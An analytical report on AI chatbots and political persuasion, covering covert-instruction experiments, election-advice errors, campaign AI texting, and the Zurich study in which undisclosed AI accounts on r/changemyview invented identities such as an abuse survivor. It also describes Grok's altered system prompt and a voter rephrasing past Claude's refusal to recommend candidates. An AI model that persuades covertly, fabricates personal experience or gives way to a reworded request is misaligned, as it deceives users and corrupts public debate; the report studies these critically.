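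The chatbot could persuade people even when its instructions were secret. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the same service. The chatbot was secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health with half of them, and to give a balanced account to the other half. Afterward, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

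The social media result is more relevant to a voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure. She has chosen the subject and reads the whole answer, so the chatbot can argue for a position right away and isn't limited to two sentences. The main experiment shows that a company would find it hard to slip politics into conversations about something else, but it is much less reassuring about slanted answers to political questions.

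### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the service felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). All four differences only just reached statistical significance, but each was at least three times as large as the change in opinion, which makes covert persuasion a poor trade-off for a company. However, the covert group didn't report trusting the service less, and used it about as much as the others during the eight weeks.

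A company would probably lose more users if its chatbot argued more forcefully. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the chatbot had answered with a covert mention and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer gave the covert reply a higher score in 67% of the pairs.

Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on the chosen issue change readily, the researchers paid people to keep talking, and the home page steered them towards economics. On abortion or immigration, there would be fewer opportunities for persuasion and fewer persuadable people. In the covert experiment, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 1.8% were about economic problems.

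Other features of the study limited the chatbot's persuasiveness. Its instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had post-trained it to persuade or given it slanted sources. Participants had used it for about four weeks, while some people have used ChatGPT for years. The consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more alert to bias than ordinary users.

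The sample also calls for caution, because fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and those who took part were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one but dropped it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted.

A small effect could still matter, because a company can change its AI's instructions for every user at once without paying to reach anybody. Among 10 million voters, a shift of one percentage point would be 100,000 people. The interval around that estimate is wide, though, from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000.

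### Voters who ask chatbots about elections

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how often people discuss politics with Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyses data that Anthropic released about April and May.

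| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public records, as the main subject | About 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

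The 0.01% figure is imprecise because it represents only about 25 of the 250,000 conversations, but the spring data give a similar figure. Free Systems found that about half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Since 0.5% of all conversations were about politics, that 3% is 0.015% of all conversations.

These small shares make political use look rarer than it is among voters. Suppose Ruth has 300 conversations with a chatbot in the autumn, mostly about work and cooking. In one, she goes through her whole ballot. That conversation is 0.3% of her total, but it could affect every choice she makes on the ballot. To know how many voters a chatbot might influence, researchers need the share of people who ever ask it about an election, which these figures don't include.

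The averages also don't show the rise in political conversations near elections. The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Elections seem to cause such increases. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and found that the primaries raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within weeks, so conversations just before an election are more likely to affect votes than earlier ones. Velez and colleagues finished their experiment about five weeks before Election Day, so it did not cover the increase just before the vote.

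People also seem to ask chatbots for help with the choices on which they are easiest to influence. Anthropic reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters know little about many of these contests, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments a chatbot changed opinions far more on an unfamiliar ballot measure than on Harris and Trump. Conversations about voting could therefore have effects well above average, even if they are rare.

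Claude's users may not be typical. Epoch AI estimated from surveys that about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026. For chatbots as a whole, NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate from Evertune, an AI marketing company, of 650,000 political questions a week, mostly to ChatGPT and Google's AI. That seems low, because about half of American adults, or roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. If each had five conversations a week and 0.51% of those conversations were about elections, there would be about 3.3 million election conversations a week.

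### Chatbots as voting advisers

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes voters who used a chatbot to help fill in their ballots. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. When she asked it to find respected progressive groups and suggest strategic options, it described each race and gave her voter guides. It also advised her to vote for Mayor Karen Bass over Nithya Raman to help stop a Republican. Robert Siebelink, facing 61 candidates for governor of California, settled on one in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done.

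Refusals to recommend a candidate therefore offer limited protection, because a voter can rephrase the question. But Taylor and Siebelink gave the chatbot their own values and asked it only to find candidates who matched. If a chatbot does this accurately, it helps people vote as they would have with more time.

A chatbot may describe candidates less neutrally than it seems to. David Rand, who also used AI to choose candidates in a school board election, told the New York Times that chatbots tend to mirror their users and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Siebelink felt well informed, but that is weak evidence that he was, since participants in persuasion experiments felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones. Yamil Velez pointed out that most voters would not otherwise spend hours doing research at the county clerk's office. A fair test would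 therefore compare the chatbot with a quick web search or with guessing.

Errors about how to vote can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results through the ordinary website.

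These questions are hard because the answers depend on local details. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that deadlines, polling places and postal ballot rules vary by state, county or precinct and change with each election. A chatbot that gives Ruth last year's registration deadline could prevent her from voting, whereas a persuasive conversation would only have a chance of changing her vote.

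*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI, which ran the test, counted 90% of the election answers as failures on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because an answer can fail for citing a source the assessors considered weak, even if everything in it is true.

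### Slanted answers that nobody ordered

A chatbot can favour one side without being told to persuade. Its training text may contain better arguments for that side, the people who rate its answers during post-training may prefer those arguments, or its web searches may turn up more material from that side.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 LLMs preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump in simulated votes, and that post-training strengthened the preference. The researchers then had 935 registered voters discuss the two candidates with one of three LLMs, none of which had been told to persuade. Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much the voters would have changed without the conversation, and the models are now more than two years old. But the result suggests that an LLM's political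 lean can affect people who ask it about politics, even if nobody told it to take a side.

Companies say they work against this. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes measuring and preventing political bias, with the aim of giving balanced answers that help people reach their own conclusions. Balance is harder than refusing to endorse candidates, because a chatbot has to choose which facts to mention in any summary of a ballot measure. Users may also check less than they used to. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, people are less likely to click on links when a search shows an AI summary, so they have fewer chances to notice what it left out.

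The Grok episode of May 2025 differed because somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the system prompt for Grok's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and began publishing the system prompts afterwards. The change avoided the problem that limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot, because Grok brought up South Africa even with people who were asking about baseball.

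The interference was obvious because Grok answers many questions in public on X, where anyone could see that a reply about a baseball player's salary had turned into one about South African farmers. Users were sharing examples within a day. Nobody measured whether the claims changed any opinions. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa, in private conversations, could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

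### Campaigns that try to change the answers

Campaigns can influence chatbots by publishing material for them to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists put more material online in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points. Marketers call this answer-engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation, the older practice of helping web pages rank well in search results.

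In a study for Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, Evertune compared chatbots' answers about the two candidates in Georgia's Senate race. It found that chatbots often cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Republicans did better on the economy, where chatbots presented their case for more energy production and cheaper government as one coherent argument but gave the Democratic case in fragments. The study suggests that chatbots are more likely to repeat a party's message if the party uses the same message in its campaign material, official records and press coverage.

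This gives campaigns a way to reach people who ignore their messages. Ruth might ignore every text and advertisement about the street closure, then ask a chatbot what the closure would do and read an answer based on one side's website. She would probably trust that answer more than a leaflet, because the campaign's name might appear only in a link.

It is less clear how much a campaign can gain this way. Evertune found that chatbots cite news coverage most, which campaigns can't rewrite. In a separate article, NOTUS reports that AI companies say they train their models to resist manipulation by political actors, and that even experts don't know how best to shape the answers. Evertune works in AI marketing, so it has an interest in finding that the answers matter and that campaigns can improve them.

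Tom Steyer's case shows how easily people can overstate chatbots' effect on voters. Steyer, a Democrat, spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third, just short of a place in the general election. Stocktonia reported on a case study by Run for Something, a progressive organisation, which found that chatbots ranked him sixth on the cost of living and on education funding. The article calls this a contributing factor in his defeat. But the chatbots may have drawn on the same news coverage as voters and ranked him low for the same reasons. To find out whether the rankings affected votes, researchers would have to show voters different rankings at random.

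### Campaign texts

Some campaigns now use AI agents to text with voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a human almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes agents that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Only some of these agents try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he used them to help people feel heard.

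Most voters don't reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports a reply rate of 1.7% for one campaign, with 10% to 20% of those who replied staying in the conversation for an hour or more. The rate was lower in Wisconsin, where a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted undecided voters before a state Supreme Court election. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports more than 1.1 million recipients and just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%.

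NPR reports a higher rate of 5% to 10% for Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting. The company also says that it sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures can be true if each voter received several texts, but sellers have a reason to quote their best figures.

At a reply rate of 1.7%, a campaign that texts 100,000 people gets 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to a conversation as persuasive as the overt one about basic income, the campaign would change about 360 choices:

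| People persuaded | Number | Effect assumed | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies | 1,700 | 21 percentage points | 357 |
| Everyone who replies | 1,700 | 3 percentage points | 51 |
| Only those who stay for an hour | 170 to 340 | 21 percentage points | 36 to 71 |

The second row is more realistic for a presidential race, since chatbots arguing for opposing sides produced a gap of only about 3 points in the share of Americans intending to vote for Harris. The third assumes that short exchanges have no effect, which is probably too strict. All three rows assume that the people who reply are as persuadable as paid participants, but many of them may already support the campaign or be replying to tell it to stop texting.

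The highest total, 357 in 100,000, equals 0.36 percentage points across everyone on the list. That is close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.28 points for mail, television and online advertisements late in a general election. So under generous assumptions, AI texting does about as well as conventional contact. It could decide a very close race, and a campaign might also want it to learn what voters think. If hundreds of voters told Ruth's council that they opposed the closure because of the pharmacy, the council could move a parking bay and say so in its next leaflet.

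Reply rates could rise if people found these conversations useful, or fall as more campaigns started them. One voter in Ohio told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and is "super, super annoyed" by them. Each campaign gains from sending another text, but people may start ignoring all political texts as the total grows.

### What election results can show

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, Democrats beat theirs by about four points in key races.

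This counts against a very large effect, but election results can't show how much AI contributed, because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without it. Republicans might have lost by more. They may also have spent heavily because they expected to lose, and polls can be wrong for many reasons, such as pollsters misjudging who will turn out.

Most of the money also went to something other than conversation. The experiments showing large effects tested chatbots that answer people, so disappointing results from advertisements are weak evidence against those findings. The low reply rates are better evidence for Tadepalli's case, because they directly measure how few people a persuasive chatbot reaches.

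The four-point polling error could also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes that chatbots lean left could argue that Democrats beat their polls because many voters consulted chatbots just before the election. That argument is no better than Tadepalli's, since it also attributes to AI a difference that has many possible causes.

An effect of the size that seems plausible would be invisible in such results. A gain of 0.36 points among the people a campaign texted would disappear in a polling error of four points. To detect it, a campaign would have to text a random part of its list and leave the rest alone. If the outcome is whether people voted, which American voter files record, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.36-point effect is:

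n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0036)² ≈ 302,000

The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome when half of the people say yes. The group in Wisconsin texted 1.1 million voters, so it could have left out 300,000 of them at random and learned whether its agent raised turnout by that much. Learning whether the agent changed how people voted is harder, because ballots are secret. A campaign could survey both groups afterwards, but few people would answer. Or it could randomise whole precincts and compare the official results, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with advertisements.

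## What undisclosed AI accounts do to trust in political discussion

An undisclosed AI account can harm a political discussion by making people trust one another less, even if it doesn't change anyone's vote. Trust here covers at least three beliefs, and a person can lose one and keep the others.

Suppose Ruth joins an online thread about closing the shopping street. She assumes that the accounts answering her belong to people. She also treats the thread as a rough guide to opinion in the city, so when thirty accounts favour the closure and five oppose it, she concludes that she is in the minority. She spends twenty minutes writing about her mother and the pharmacy because she thinks somebody might consider it.

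| What Ruth trusts | How hidden AI could damage it | How she might react |
|---|---|---|
| The other party is human | She learns that an account she argued with was AI | She doubts the next stranger, who may be real |
| Apparent majorities are real | One operator runs many of the accounts that agree, as in a swarm | She dismisses agreement even when it is genuine |
| Argument is worth the effort | Her opponent can't change its mind and uses what she tells it, which are Harari's two losses | She writes less, or leaves |

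Lower trust is sometimes warranted. If a fifth of the accounts in a thread are AI and Ruth thinks almost none are, she would judge the thread better by trusting it less. Suspicion does harm when she overestimates how many accounts are AI, or when she can't tell which ones are and discounts them all equally. So it matters both how many hidden AI accounts there are and what people do when they suspect one.

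### The University of Zurich experiment

The best-documented case took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that convince them to reconsider.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich joined these arguments through undisclosed AI accounts. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

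1. An LLM screened out new posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
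3. For personalised replies, another LLM guessed those details from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
4. The LLMs drafted 16 replies, and an LLM judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher first checked that it wasn't harmful.

Many of the accounts invented identities to support their arguments. *META*, a public statement by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of them. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

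In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to label the 1,532 comments that later became public. About 43% claimed an identity for the author, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an LLM does not have. About 93% disagreed with the poster on something, though 73% also conceded a point. Jaidka and Ahmed count 46% as targeting the reader's identity, but their examples include comments that only mention teenagers or American tourists, so the share aimed at the poster personally is probably lower.

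The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's members on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the CMV Mod Team said it would have refused permission if asked. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

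The ethics review was also disputed. According to the moderators, the committee had approved "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants and follow the platform's rules.

The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reported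 that a Swiss data protection official was concerned about user profiling.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still believe they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented below the article that they would become impossible to persuade if undisclosed AI accounts were common, because they change their mind only when they sense a real person on the other side. Another didn't see why it mattered who wrote the words if the words had an effect.

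Each reader is right about a different kind of argument. If an account cites a budget table, Ruth can check the table, and it hardly matters who wrote the comment. But if a man says that he is Black and opposes Black Lives Matter because of something that happened to him, the value of his comment as evidence depends mostly on his being a real person. If he is invented, Ruth learns nothing from the comment about what any Black man thinks. Hidden AI therefore does the most damage where people argue from experience, as the Zurich accounts did in about two thirds of their comments.

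### Why the claimed success proves little

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

According to the draft, the AI accounts persuaded people three to six times as often as humans did, and the personalised replies outperformed about 99% of the forum's users. The posters were unpaid and didn't know they were in a study. If the figures were sound, they would be serious evidence against the limited-reach view.

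One problem is missing data. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478. People who delete a post within hours probably haven't awarded many deltas, so dropping those posts may have inflated the rate. If the three groups were equally large, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Assuming that the deleted posts produced none:

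70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. Either rate is more than twice the human baseline but well below six times. It is unclear from the draft whether the baseline also excludes deleted posts. If it does, the original comparison is fairer than this correction suggests.

The baseline is also weak because it includes every direct reply by a human, even those written in a minute. The AI posted the best of 16 drafts, with a median length of 226 words. The researchers say their results held after they adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared, but they did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI, so they can't separate skill at arguing from effort.

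A delta also doesn't measure how much someone's opinion changed. People come to r/changemyview to have their views challenged, and they may award a delta for one good point while keeping most of their original view. No follow-up survey measured their opinions. Velez and colleagues measured opinions separately from the chat and found that covert persuasion barely changed them, but the participants in that study had not asked anyone to change their minds.

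The AI's invented experience also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A human who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor in one thread and a veteran in the next might earn more deltas too. The draft can't show how much of the AI's success came from argument and how much from lying.

Random assignment does allow a comparison between the three kinds of reply. Personalised replies did one percentage point better than generic ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the profiling, which people found among the most offensive parts of the experiment, seems to have made almost no difference. This fits the small effect of personalisation in survey experiments.

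Outsiders can't do much to settle the remaining questions because, as Jaidka and Ahmed point out, the public data don't show which model or which kind of reply produced each comment. They also mention that forum members asked how the researchers knew that the posters they had persuaded were human.

### How much discussion is machine-written

The largest study of Reddit, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), found little AI text in political discussion, at least until the end of 2024. The researchers ran a detector over comments posted in 51 forums between January 2022 and December 2024. Forums devoted to discussion had the least AI text. In r/politics, the share of long comments that the detector flagged peaked at 1.28%, in September 2023. The peak was 6.33% in r/askscience and 8.46% in r/teenagers.

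Newer figures are higher, though they don't measure quite the same thing. According to PPC Land, Pangram, which sells AI detection, collected about a million posts from users of its browser extension who had agreed to share their data. Pangram left out posts under 50 words.

| Material | Period | Share flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments in r/politics (La Cava and colleagues) | Peak month, 2023 | 1.28% |
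| Reddit, 50 to 250 words (The Decoder, from Pangram) | April to June 2026 | 3% |
| Reddit, over 250 words (same) | April to June 2026 | 13% |
| X, 50 to 250 words (same) | April to June 2026 | 9% |
| X, over 250 words (same) | April to June 2026 | 29% |

Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies, where most of the arguing happens, as human. Its sample consists of what the extension's users scrolled past, and people who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else. The figures also cover all subjects, and marketing probably accounts for much of the AI text.

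In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Reddit forums where people ask for practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with hobby forums, such as r/knitting, up to November 2025. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums. They found no extra rise in the comments, where people answer.

All of these studies measure the share of AI-written text, which is a poor guide to the share of hidden AI accounts. If Ruth writes her comment about the pharmacy and asks ChatGPT to tidy it up, a detector may flag it, even though she is a real person who means what she wrote and can change her mind. A detector may also miss an AI agent instructed to write like a tired commuter. The first error makes hidden accounts look more common than they are, and the second makes them look rarer.

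A platform-wide average can also obscure a high share of AI posts in a single thread. If AI writes 3% of the posts on a platform, the share could be close to zero in most threads and half in the one about Ruth's street. La Cava and colleagues found that a small fraction of users often produced most of a forum's AI text. That concentration matters more than the overall rate for trust in apparent majorities.

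### Detector error

An LLM tends to produce words to which it assigns a high probability. Fast-DetectGPT, the detector that both Reddit studies used, therefore uses an LLM to measure how predictable a text is compared with alternative wordings, and gives unusually predictable text a high score. But some people write predictably too, and Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that such detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Short comments are also hard to judge because they contain few words to measure.

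The share of posts that a detector flags therefore mixes real detections with false alarms:

share flagged = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI text and flags 3% of a forum. If it also flags 0.5% of human text, the true AI share is:

(3% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%) ≈ 3.1%

If the detector flags 2.5% of human text as AI-written, the true share of AI text is only 0.6%, and most of the text it flagged was written by people.

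*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing in one in ten of 10,000 webpages collected in July 2026. Fortune (2026) puts the figure five years earlier at about 2%. Few people used LLMs to write webpages in 2021, so most of that 2% was probably false alarms, and the real share in July 2026 may be nearer 8%.

La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only if the detector rated it at least 99% likely to be AI-written and it had at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words. That left 9 million of their 38 million comments. The rule reduces false alarms, but it misses disguised AI text and ignores the short replies that fill most political threads. Some false alarms may also remain. They found consistently high rates in r/teenagers, whose members they describe as early adopters, but their data begin eleven months before ChatGPT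 came out.

Ibrahim and Zaki compared average detector scores across forums rather than labelling individual texts. They subtracted the rise in hobby forums from the rise in advice forums, so any error that stayed constant in both would cancel out. They also found that Fast-DetectGPT couldn't reliably tell AI comments from human ones and added a second detector. La Cava and colleagues relied on Fast-DetectGPT for comments, although the comments they studied were longer and so easier to judge.

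*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder method, inferring LLM use in political comments from signs such as length, passive verbs and predictability. It sorted comments with a rough percentile cutoff, which labels a fixed share of them as LLM-assisted however many really are. A long, formal comment by a retired lawyer could easily be mislabeled. The study's comparisons may still be informative on average across millions of comments, but they can't be used to estimate how common AI is.

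### Whether people recognise AI

The Zurich researchers report that nobody on r/changemyview ever raised the concern that their comments were AI-generated, but members may have had suspicions and kept quiet or stopped replying. The forum's Rule 3 evidently discourages such accusations, because the moderators had to explain that it didn't stop members from discussing the fake accounts in replies to their announcement.

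Reddit itself did better at catching the accounts. The researchers used 34 by Jaidka and Ahmed's count, and Reddit had removed all but 13 for breaking its terms of service by the time the moderators published their list. It presumably noticed how the accounts behaved, and may not have known that an LLM was writing for them.

The public comments cover 1,515 threads, almost always with only one comment in each, so a typical poster had a single reply from a stranger to judge by. To catch an invented biography, the poster would have had to read the account's other comments and look for contradictions.

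Jaidka and Ahmed cite several earlier studies in which people struggled to tell AI text from human text. An operator can make this harder by slowing an AI down and shortening its messages. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, these changes raised ratings of how human-like the AI seemed. But the researchers never asked participants to guess whether their partner was an AI, so the ratings don't show how many people were fooled.

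Polls are less useful, because they measure people's confidence that they can spot AI content rather than their ability to do it. Pangram's *67% of People Consuming Online Content Are Spotting Misleading Info from AI* (2026) describes a YouGov survey in which 2,557 people said whether they thought they could spot misleading AI content. Someone who misses every AI comment she reads has no way of knowing that, and may honestly answer yes.

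### Covert influence operations

Governments and firms that run fake accounts have more reason than academics to stay hidden. Outsiders know about them partly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse of their products. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 report as evidence that covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. Jaidka and Ahmed refer to operations from 2024 that used OpenAI's models to generate comments and fake personas but failed to gain traction.

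Two-way conversation is a real change because it gives an influence operation the main advantage that persuasive chatbots have over posts. But the operation still has to find people who will talk. The number of messages sent or fake personas created is weak evidence of how many real people read the messages, and weaker evidence of whether anybody changed their mind.

Threat reports also cover a skewed sample of operations. An AI company can see what an operator asked its model to write, but it usually can't see who read the result. A social media platform can see the readers, but may not know that an LLM wrote the posts. Neither will learn much about a careful operator who runs an open model on their own computers. The detected operations are therefore likely to be among the clumsier ones, and their small audiences don't show that undetected operations have small audiences too.

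### Suspicion, participation and civility

The shared-discussion view predicts that people who suspect bots will trust less, take part less and perhaps behave worse. Direct causal evidence for this in political discussion is limited. Most of the relevant studies measure what happened as AI spread, and none described here randomly assigned people in a real political forum to be made more suspicious.

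Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that people left advice forums after ChatGPT's release. They compared posting in 26 advice forums with posting in 90 hobby forums, in the six months after the release and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice forums rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. But these people were asking about problems such as leases and broken laptops, and people arguing about immigration may care much more about whether a human is replying.

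Ibrahim and Zaki also found that posts in forums for idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby forums after ChatGPT appeared. Those forums had been shrinking at about that rate for years, so the drop may not be an effect of AI. Ibrahim and Zaki checked this by rerunning the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. Anyone studying trust who finds that political forums have become quieter since 2022 would need to run the same check.

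Wang and colleagues, however, found that comments on Reddit's largest political forum became less toxic and hostile after ChatGPT's release, even though liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The fall in toxicity was equivalent to moving a typical comment to about the 20th percentile of toxicity. Toxicity also fell among comments they classified as human, which they interpret as a change in the forum's norms.

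That shift is large relative to the amount of AI text that detectors find. If La Cava and colleagues are even roughly right, AI wrote only a percent or two of the long comments in r/politics, presumably the same forum. So few polite comments could barely move the average by themselves. Either AI was far more common than the detector showed, or humans became politer in response to a small number of AI comments, or something else calmed the forum at the same time. One candidate is the end of the US midterm elections, three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Wang and colleagues ran tests that count against this explanation, but other causes are hard to rule out with only one release date to study. Hardly anyone suspected political bots of using ChatGPT in its first weeks, so the study provides little evidence about suspicion.

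The closest evidence on whether people still make the effort to argue is Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they believe they are talking to an AI. If the same is true in political discussion, Ruth might put less effort into a reply as soon as she suspects a bot, even if the account belongs to a person. But Ruth would only be guessing, while Tomaino's participants believed they knew whether they were talking to an AI.

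An experiment could separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the bots themselves. Researchers would invite people into small discussion groups on a local issue and vary two things at random. The percentages are invented, and show the share of people who answer at least one objection:

| | No warning | Warning that some members may be AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is human | 40% | 34% |
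| A fifth of members are hidden AI | 41% | 33% |

In this example, the warning causes a six-point drop in groups without bots, while unsuspected bots make almost no difference. That pattern would support the claim that fear of bots can damage a discussion that contains none. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 1,000 people in each cell, and more because group members would influence one another. The researchers would have to get consent to possible deception beforehand and explain everything afterwards, which the Zurich team did not do.

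Researchers could run an easier test using the Zurich disclosure. On 26 April 2025, members of r/changemyview learned that AI accounts had been arguing with them for months, while members of similar forums had less reason to worry. Researchers could compare the number of posts, the length of replies and the rate of deltas before and after that date, using other debate forums as controls, and repeat the comparison at earlier dates as a check. News of the experiment spread well beyond r/changemyview, so this comparison would probably underestimate the effect.

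### When humans look like bots

Suspicion also falls on people who haven't done anything wrong. If Pangram is right that 98% of Reddit replies are human, even a careful reader will mostly accuse humans. Take 1,000 replies, 20 of them by AI, and a reader who recognises 60% of the AI replies and wrongly suspects 5% of the human ones:

AI replies suspected: 20 × 60% = 12
human replies suspected: 980 × 5% = 49

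Four in five of the accounts this reader suspects belong to people, even though she is much better than chance at telling AI accounts from human ones. If readers rely on the same cues as AI detectors, they will wrongly suspect people writing in a second language, and anyone who writes long, tidy paragraphs, more often than others. Someone who is wrongly suspected can't easily prove that what they say about their family is true.

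Loose figures about bots make this worse. In the comments under Retraction Watch's article, one reader wrote that they had no doubts about the people in their small Reddit group for fans of a video game, many of whom they knew well. Another replied that Reddit was basically 95% bots and advised them to check. Fortune reports that, by Cloudflare's count, bots made 61.9% of search requests on one day in August 2026. That figure measures requests, not comments, but people could easily take it to mean that most commenters are fake.

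These exchanges are anecdotes, so they don't show how often people in political threads accuse real users of being AI, or what the accused do next. A false accusation could damage all three kinds of trust at once, because Ruth would take it to mean that others doubt she is real, won't count her opinion and don't intend to answer her argument. An opponent who has run out of arguments can also make the accusation in bad faith.

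### Asking Grok in public

People on X regularly and deliberately bring AI into their arguments by tagging Grok in a reply, and its answer appears in the thread for everyone to read. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Grok in the wild* (2026), by Mei and colleagues, among studies showing that users call on AI in public political debates. *Asking Grok* (2026), by Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, reports that people mostly want context or a check on a claim. Most users ask only once, and the answers reach limited audiences.

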